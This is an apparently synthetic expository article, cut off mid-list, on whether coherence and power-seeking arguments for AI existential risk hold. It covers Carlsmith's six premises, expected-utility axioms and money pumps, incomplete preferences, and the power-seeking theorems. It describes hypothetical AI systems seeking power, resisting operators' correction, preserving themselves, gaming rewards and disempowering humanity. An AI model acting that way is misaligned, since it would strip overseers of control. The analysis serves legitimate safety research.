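# Does context-bound capability undercut the coherent-agent assumption in AI risk arguments?

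## What the risk argument assumes about an AI agent

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could disempower humanity assume that such an AI would be a coherent agent, meaning a system with general competence, mutually consistent preferences and a goal that persists across situations. This assumption lets people predict a good deal about the system without knowing how it works, much as economists predict what a firm will do by assuming it maximises profit. In particular, a coherent agent with the wrong goal would have reason to work around the people who try to correct it.

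Critics have attacked the picture of AI as a coherent agent in two ways. Some hold that capability always belongs to a model together with its setting, meaning everything outside the model that its performance depends on, such as the prompt, tools, software, other agents and institutions. Others argue that trained models behave more like a collection of skills and characters than like one agent. Whether either criticism weakens the case for worry depends on how much of this picture the case uses.

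### Models, agents and goals

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of writing, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats.

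After this process, a model will continue almost any text in almost any manner, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as several thousand good replies to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, which needs no such examples, the model attempts a task and a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

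Software developers use "AI agent" to mean a language model running in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model outputs a command, such as one to search the web or edit a file. The program executes the command and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the budget runs out. Philosophers use "agent" more strictly, to mean something that uses a representation of the world to pursue objectives. A language model in a loop may or may not meet that definition.

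A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. The usual sign of a goal is that when an obstacle blocks one way of reaching an outcome, the system finds another. Success at a task does not show which goal the system has. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with goals that its developers never intended may still appear helpful when that serves those goals.

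Decision theory, the formal study of choice, replaces the loose notion of a goal with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better ones. Since an action can lead to several outcomes, the theory judges it by its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is the action, the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and u(o) is its utility. An action with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore choose it over a sure 4 but not over a sure 6. The agent's code need not contain the utility function, which can simply describe any agent whose choices follow the right pattern. Some theorists argue that a competent agent must follow this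 pattern, because others could exploit any departures from it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), presents the case for worry as six premises about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the argument and names its premises Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

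Possibility is the premise that it will become feasible, technically and financially, to build AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system does better than the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
- Agentic planning: the system pursues objectives by making plans and carrying them out, and it relies on a model of the world to do so.
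- Strategic awareness: that model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and estimated a roughly 65% chance that they would become feasible by 2070. A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves with the help of a model of the game, so Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. A language model counts as a planner only if it chooses its outputs in order to promote some objective, so writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough.

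The definition of planning is deliberately permissive. A system meets it if its behaviour is close enough to planning for an observer to predict it on that basis. Carlsmith does not assume that the system maximises expected utility, plans in all circumstances, or has objectives that are long-term or constant across circumstances. The system can also consist of several programs. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's strategic planning with several narrow systems, which together aim at lawful profit although none of them does so alone. One generates plans, another forecasts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks a plan into sub-tasks.

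The Incentives premise is that people will have strong reasons to build and deploy APS systems. Carlsmith gives most weight to their usefulness, since tasks like running a company or a research programme seem to require planning with a broad understanding of the situation. He adds that training a general planner and then specialising it may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and that planning might emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it. He is wary of this reasoning, noting that people have a poor record of inferring that a machine will need some ability for a task because humans use it. He would be substantially reassured if APS systems turned out to have no special usefulness.

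In Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith claims that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build systems that sometimes would, yet look attractive enough to deploy. He is concerned with faults in a system's objectives rather than its competence, which he likens to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Such faults can arise when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. One system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Such faults can also arise when the reward is exactly right. If a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, a system may learn to look for arrows, and its behaviour won't reveal this until someone puts an arrow elsewhere.

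The Power-Seeking premise is that some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power, with a high impact that Carlsmith illustrates as more than $1 trillion of damage in total. The argument links bad objectives to power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few means, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal. Much bad behaviour doesn't involve seeking power. For example, Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. People may suffer, but the danger is much greater if the system also hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists the operators who try to take back control.

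Expecting the worse case requires inferring that if a system is planning in pursuit of a bad objective in some circumstance, power would serve that objective there, and the system's model of the world puts it in a position to recognise this, then by default it will seek power there. Carlsmith lists this inference among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, because the prediction may fail for systems that are planners only in a weak or loose sense. Much of the evidence about coherence bears on this inference.

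Disempowerment is the premise that such power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Because the premise concerns aggregate power-seeking, many systems could together cause this outcome without any one of them being dominant. Catastrophe is the premise that this disempowerment would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's rough probabilities for the six premises gave an overall probability of about 5% in 2021, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022.

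### Three claims about coherence

The phrase "coherent agent" combines three claims that need different evidence. Unity of capability means that skill in different domains comes from one shared competence. Consistency of preference means that a system's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, whatever the wording or setting. Persistence of goal means that a system keeps pursuing the same end over time and across tasks.

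A system can have unity of capability, consistent preferences or persistence without having the other two. Suppose a freight company runs an office assistant, a route-ranker and a yard scheduler. The assistant has unity of capability, because it drafts contracts, writes code and plans journeys out of one general competence. But its choice between rail and road flips when a manager rewords the question, and it drops every task at the end of the session. The route-ranker has consistent preferences, because it orders routes by cost however anyone phrases the request, but it has no other skill and pursues nothing between requests. The scheduler has persistence, because it works month after month to keep containers moving. But its developers assembled it from separate parts with no shared competence, and its preferences are circular: it prefers paying overtime to hiring a crane, hiring a crane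 to delaying a ship, and delaying a ship to paying overtime.

Published versions of the risk argument differ in how much of this they require. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, includes among the preconditions that some systems "pursue goals consistently over long time periods", and she matches this condition to Carlsmith's agentic planning. Carlsmith's own definition does not include it. If capable models turned out to abandon their goals halfway through long tasks, that would count directly against Hadshar's precondition. It would not conflict with Carlsmith's definition, and could weaken his argument only at a later step, for example by making a sustained bid for power less likely. Thorstad points out that many arguments that AI agents will pursue power make a different assumption, about consistency. They treat the agents as having goals and optimising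 them, often in something like the expected-utility sense, and he remarks that this may not be obvious.

These questions now concern systems that do substantial work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that leading models finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. However, METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed for them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, with success ranging from 79% at checking training runs to 25% at complex code for running models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard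 for an employee.

Unevenness of this kind could come from a single shared competence with gaps or from a set of separate skills, so it does not settle whether capability is unified.

Because Carlsmith's premises are conditional on one another, the overall probability is the product of six numbers. Evidence that halves one of them halves the total if the others stay the same, but the same evidence may change the others too. A model whose objectives shift with its setting might be unlikely to sustain a long effort to gain power, which would lower the probability of Power-Seeking. The same model might also be harder to vouch for in untested settings, which would strengthen Alignment Difficulty. The question is therefore whether evidence against unified capability, consistent preferences or persistent goals weakens the argument from power-seeking, and which of the six premises it weakens.

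## Proofs about consistent preferences

Theorists have tried to prove one part of the coherent-agent picture, that an agent's preferences will be consistent. They start from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which gives the exact conditions under which an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Some writers on AI argue that any sufficiently capable system will meet those conditions.

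### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a sure outcome is a lottery with a single entry. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The conditions, or axioms, are these, as Thornley (2023) states them in *There are no coherence theorems*:

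- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, whatever Z and p are. Someone who prefers the train to the coach should also prefer a coin flip between the train and staying at home to a coin flip between the coach and staying at home.
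- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to a sure Y, and prefers a sure Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

A utility function can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms.

The utility numbers come from choices between gambles. For example, a traveller might prefer a week in Rome to a week in Lyon, and Lyon to a week at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, then offer the traveller a choice between Lyon for sure and a gamble that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise. The traveller takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and Lyon when p is close to 0. The axioms guarantee a single value of p in between at which the traveller is indifferent, and if that value is 0.7, the utility of Lyon is 0.7. The independence axiom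 ensures that the same three utilities predict the traveller's choices among more complicated gambles over these outcomes. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each changes no choice.

The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. Someone who violates one has made no mathematical error, and the theorem does not show that they lose anything by doing so. The claim that capable AI will satisfy the axioms needs a further argument.

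### The money pump

The usual further argument is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent would accept one by one but that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $1 to trade any of these for the one it prefers. It begins with A and $10. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1, and the agent accepts both offers for the same reason. It now has A again but only $7, and it would accept the first offer again.

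No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). The agent has also followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have been better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. It could have refused every trade and kept both A and the $10.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses such cases to argue for expected utility. Suppose a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, but refuses to spend $10,000 on hygiene training that would save a hundred patients. The same budget could save more people, so the argument does not depend on a trader exploiting the administrator. Apart from complications with purchases too large for the budget,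 an administrator who leaves no such improvements available will act as if each life had a consistent price, even if they find the idea repugnant.

The same reasoning extends to an agent that values several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she treated an orange as worth 4 apples in the first trade and 2 or 3 in the others. If she had used one exchange rate throughout, her trades would have fitted a utility function. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights the utility of each by its probability. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, then a coin flip between 1 orange and 3 plums has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so Alice should give up an apple for it.

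Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argues that people may be unable to see a powerful machine intelligence's remaining inconsistencies, so it would still look to them like an agent with consistent preferences. None of this determines what such an agent would want, because any consistent ranking of A, B and C avoids the money pump, including one that most people would find appalling.

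### Whether any behaviour fails the test

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligent system would look like an expected-utility maximiser but denies that this would reveal much. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he constructs a utility function that fits any behaviour whatsoever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

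U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the agent does, it gets the maximum at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises this function, as does a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither appears to be pursuing anything, and no series of trades can exploit either of them. The construction works because the utility function covers whole histories. A utility function over snapshots of the world would rule out more behaviour, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system must have one. He argues that intelligence and the theorem do not by themselves establish that a system has goals, though he allows that people may well build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

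Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, whereas forecasts concern what is likely. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also distinguishes an agent's behaviour from what produces it. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the evening, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the argument ends. Similarly, a robot that twitches because its urges conflict has a reason to change, even though some utility function fits all of its twitches.

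Her more practical case is an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The owner now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. An observer could say the program prefers exactly this sequence. But if it actually prefers more money to less and better memberships to worse, and weighs these inconsistently, it has an incentive to correct itself, and its owner and developers have a similar incentive to correct it.

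Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it started but less wasteful. An agent that trades a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. Because it wastes less, it will pursue its aims more forcefully. She does not know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her reply also depends on the system having something like preferences inside it, so it barely applies to an agent that merely tends to behave in certain ways.

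In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell respond mathematically to Shah's construction. They consider an agent that cares only about the state of the world at one final moment, and whose current state and action together determine the next state. For example, a machine can turn a dial to red, green or blue once a minute, and only the dial's position at noon matters. The machine always leaves the dial where it finds it. Leaving the dial on red just before noon is optimal only if red is worth at least as much as either green or blue. The same reasoning applies to green and blue, so the machine's policy is optimal only if all three positions have the same value, in which case it has nothing to achieve.

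The general proof works backwards from the final states. Let V(S, t) be the best final value the agent can still reach from state S at time t. An optimal agent always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. If it sometimes picks state A when B is available and sometimes picks B when A is available, at the same time t, then V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two are equal. The final states it goes on to reach from A and from B must then be equally valuable. If such ties connect every final state, the behaviour is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent among them. If they don't, the behaviour is also optimal for an agent that prefers some final states to others.

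This proof involves no traders, and it does exclude some behaviour, but only by assuming that the agent values nothing except a distant result. If the agent can also gain value at earlier steps, every policy is again optimal for some set of values, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. They also warn that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. A commenter on their theorem asked for the missing argument that a superintelligence would come from this restricted class of agents. Persistent goals are very nearly a premise of the theorem, so it cannot be evidence that real systems have them.

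### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also violate the axioms by failing to rank some options at all. Thornley reviewed the results commonly cited as coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with badly formed degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

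Completeness matters most here because a gap in preferences is easily mistaken for indifference. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gains an eleventh. But a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. No utility function captures this, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, which the person values differently.

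Such a person seems vulnerable to a money pump. They might trade A+ for B, since they do not prefer A+ to B, and then trade B for A, since they do not prefer B to A. They would end up with the egg but without the dollar. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, though, they could have refused either trade without acting against any preference.

Thornley therefore proposes a rule against choosing any option worse than one you have already turned down. After trading A+ for the album, the person refuses to trade the album for A, because A is worse than A+. They have no preference between the album and A+, so they have not ended up with anything worse than they started with.

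Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have moved on.

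Some critics doubt that following the rule differs from acquiring a preference. An agent that follows the rule and has turned down A+ will always choose the album over the plain egg, as would an agent that preferred the album all along. But the first agent could have chosen either one if it had never been offered A+. Its choices depend on its past, so this kind of incompleteness is a form of sensitivity to setting.

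Another criticism is that gaps in preferences cost an agent gains even when they cause no losses. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, model an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The values they give the three toppings that matter are:

| Topping | John | David |
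|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain from moving from mushroom to pepperoni, but their vetoes block the route through anchovy. So they sign a contract giving up these two vetoes. Suppose on 50 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Without the contract, they refuse every offer, and John's total value is 150 while David's is 200. With it, they accept every offer, and John's total rises to 200 and David's to 250.

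The contract may need a random element. If there are only 10 mushroom evenings and 90 anchovy evenings, always giving up his veto would lower David's total from 280 to 210. If he instead gives it up on one anchovy evening in nine, chosen at random, then on average anchovy comes up as often as before and 10 evenings of pepperoni replace the 10 of mushroom. David's expected total rises from 280 to 290, and John's from 110 to 120. The contract removes the gap, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with such gaps will generally have an incentive to remove them.

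They call their argument a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign, and the bargain may fail if they expect different offers. The committee is also only one way to model a missing preference. An agent could lack a preference because it lacks information, and then there may be no members to strike a bargain.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) derives conditions under which an agent could keep the gaps in its preferences without accepting sure losses or forgoing sure gains. The agent follows a rule for choosing among whole plans rather than single trades. A commenter objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the process by which an agent's choices close its own gaps, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. If the objection holds, the agent avoids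 exploitation by settling at the outset what the gaps had left open.

Thornley's negative point still holds after these replies, because none of them includes a theorem showing that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid sure losses. They identify an incentive for the agent to fill gaps in its preferences, which varies with its opportunities to make contracts or modify itself.

### Bales's three premises

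The philosopher Adam Bales has tried to state the whole argument precisely enough to test. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems at least roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive work. His definition allows this work to draw on many distinct skills, so it does not assume unity of capability. He gives the argument three premises:

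- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, a money pump threatens any agent that violates it.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be open to money pumps.
- Informativeness: knowing that such a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. The agent may be overpaying, but each payment reduces its risk, so it is not certain to lose. A system that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would behave like this, and a trader might still struggle to profit from it. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's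 behaviour, though he does not argue this in detail.

The case for Avoidance is that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will work to make AI more competent, and that exploitable systems are less competent. But company boards also face harsh competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking while the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because circular preferences rarely do them much harm.

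Bales thinks that AI developers could face a similar trade-off. A money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could often deceive or threaten the agent instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Effort spent on consistency also can't go to other improvements, such as a better understanding of financial markets, and maximising expected utility over a detailed picture of the world can take more computation than is feasible. Even a system that designs its own successor has a reason not to make that successor consistent. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of those preferences and might spend resources on outcomes that the original system considers worse.

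These considerations weaken Avoidance but don't remove the pressure behind it. Bales proposes a more modest version, in which AI becomes more consistent than it would otherwise have been, especially in situations that it meets often and in which others might exploit it. That consistency would be local and approximate, which is much less than the coherent-agent assumption requires.

He rejects Informativeness because, as Shah argues, every behaviour fits some utility function. To make a prediction, one must first narrow down the utility functions an AI might have, perhaps by studying how training shapes current systems or by assuming that simple functions are more likely. The prediction may then come mostly from this knowledge of the system's goals.

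### Preferences that depend on the setting

An agent whose preferences change with its setting seems easy to exploit. Grace imagines one that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. A trader can sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones every Tuesday and buy the ball back for ten every Wednesday, so the agent loses five blue balls a week, or 260 a year.

But suppose the agent values having a red ball on a Tuesday. Then it has traded its five blue balls for something it values, so Grace finds no internal pressure for it to change. Bales makes the same point about an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. If it prefers a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, each penny gets it something it prefers at the time.

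Formally, the rescue consists in counting the setting as part of the outcome. With c for the setting, the expected utility of an action becomes

EU(a | c) = Σ P(o | a, c) × u(o, c).

The function u can rank A above B in one setting and B above A in another without contradiction, because "A in the first setting" and "A in the second setting" count as different outcomes. A context-bound agent can therefore satisfy all four axioms. But completeness requires it to compare outcomes across settings, which may give it a preference about which setting it is in. An agent that ranks options only within each setting has gaps in its preferences, and Thornley's rule can protect it instead.

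This rescue weakens the consistency requirement. Ten options make 45 pairs, and an agent that always picks the same member of each pair can behave in 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. Only 3,628,800 of these fit a ranking of the ten options, roughly one in ten million, so consistency excludes almost every pattern if all the choices occur in one setting. But if each pair comes up in its own setting, and u may differ freely between settings, all 35 trillion patterns are consistent. Shah's utility function is the extreme case. It fits a twitching robot because it treats every history as a separate setting.

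How much the theorem excludes therefore depends on which differences between settings the agent may count as differences in outcome. The axioms don't specify which, so the answer has to come from what the agent cares about. The freight company's office assistant, for example, switches between rail and road when a manager rewords the question. If each change of booking costs $50, rewording the question and then returning to the original wording makes the company spend $100 to move a container from rail to road and back. The company cares only about the container, so by its standards the $100 is wasted, even though one could call the assistant consistent by attributing to it a preference for rail under one wording and road under the other.

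The company's interest creates pressure for consistency that the assistant's own preferences may not. Grace describes the same conflict in her red-ball example. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. Owners can retrain such a system, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result would penalise the wasted $100. But these corrections only fix inconsistencies that somebody notices or that training happens to include, so a system could become consistent in the settings it was trained on while its preferences still shift in settings nobody has tested.

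## Arguments and theorems on power-seeking

Consistent preferences alone do not make an agent dangerous, since it could consistently want something harmless. The argument for AI risk adds instrumental convergence, the claim that the same few means help with almost any final goal. If this is true, people can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants.

### From useful means to catastrophe

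In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system that pursues a goal efficiently has a reason to keep running, because being disabled would end its progress towards almost any objective. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he did not assume anyone would program a survival instinct into the machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the thesis in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the five means he thought would be useful for most goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers group most of these together as power. Bostrom paired the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, even a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of π would have reason to acquire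 unlimited resources and remove potential threats, including people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an exception to keeping one's present goals, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it.

Thorstad splits the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal Realization: certain means would raise the chances of achieving an agent's goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
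- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

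The first claim can also be true without the second because pursuing something useful can have drawbacks. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) that a billion dollars would help him, but he is unlikely to try for it because he values the time more and would probably fail. A drawback is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so replying that a superintelligent machine could get such things with few drawbacks already assumes something about what the machine wants.

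Defenders of the third claim usually argue that developers will deploy misaligned systems, that is, systems with goals people would not want them to have. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. A catastrophe requires a system that gives little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or one that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

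The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test drugs. When Thorstad proposed this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that models trained on most areas of human knowledge are unlikely to misread their instructions so badly. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how an agent built on the model would act when the plan served its task. Only tests of the agent's behaviour can show that.

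### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to replace this informal reasoning with proofs. In a simple case, an agent can shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it picks one of two rooms, A or B, and remains there. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 are assigned at random, one to each final state (Off, A and B), so the six possible assignments are equally likely. Shutting down is best only when Off has the 2, which happens in two of the six. In the other four, or two thirds of cases, the agent does best by staying on and going to the room with the 2.

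Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this result for Markov decision processes, which have a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward.

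The proof exchanges the rewards of Off and A. This swap turns each distribution of rewards in which Off is best into a different one in which staying on is best, so the group that favours staying on is at least as large as the group that favours Off. It is strictly larger, because when B has the highest reward, staying on is best both before and after the swap.

In general, suppose that the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after another, and that the agent can reach these futures only through the two actions. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second is. The paper's title uses "tend to" only in this sense.

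The conditions are easier to meet when the agent maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Optimal policies then tend to avoid ending in any one inescapable state if the agent could settle in several others. Suppose the agent can either shut down or settle in one of 99 other states, and the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the hundred. Shutting down is then best only 1% of the time. Similarly, under most reward functions the optimal policy keeps Pac-Man alive, although few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

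Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is an average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of *s* itself, because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state where the agent chooses between A and B has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

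Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal only a third of the time and the second is optimal the rest of the time, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour.

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the state it is in and follows an optimal policy, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the second assumption. Its version covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, along with many others that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. The main dispute is therefore about whether counting rearranged rewards provides any evidence about the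 goals that training produces.

Thorstad thinks we learn little from how many rearrangements of an agent's values favour seeking power, because the agent acts on the values it has. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values over the four outcomes favour a crime, but this does not make a crime likely. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, because designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

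Thorstad's second objection is that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose developers replace Off with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the agent could settle in eight states inside Dreamland and only two outside it, A and B, then entering Dreamland is best in eight cases out of ten. Taken as a prediction, this would mean that developers could make agents harmless by adding more sheep-counting states. If a sensible agent would instead treat the eight states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its choices. A similar problem arose with consistent preferences, where the result depended on which differences between settings counted as differences in outcome.

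He also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 will gather resources at others' expense. An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power as they define it.

### What random goals predict

The theorem may still describe what to expect when nothing is known about an agent's goals. Gallow grants Bostrom this assumption and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. Sia may care about anything, including which action she takes, so in a one-off choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

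A critic of his draft objected that one-off choices are beside the point, because instrumental convergence concerns getting into a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had extended the results to sequences of choices. He finds three biases:

- Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results tends to have a middling expected utility, because good and bad results average out, so it is less often the best of several options.
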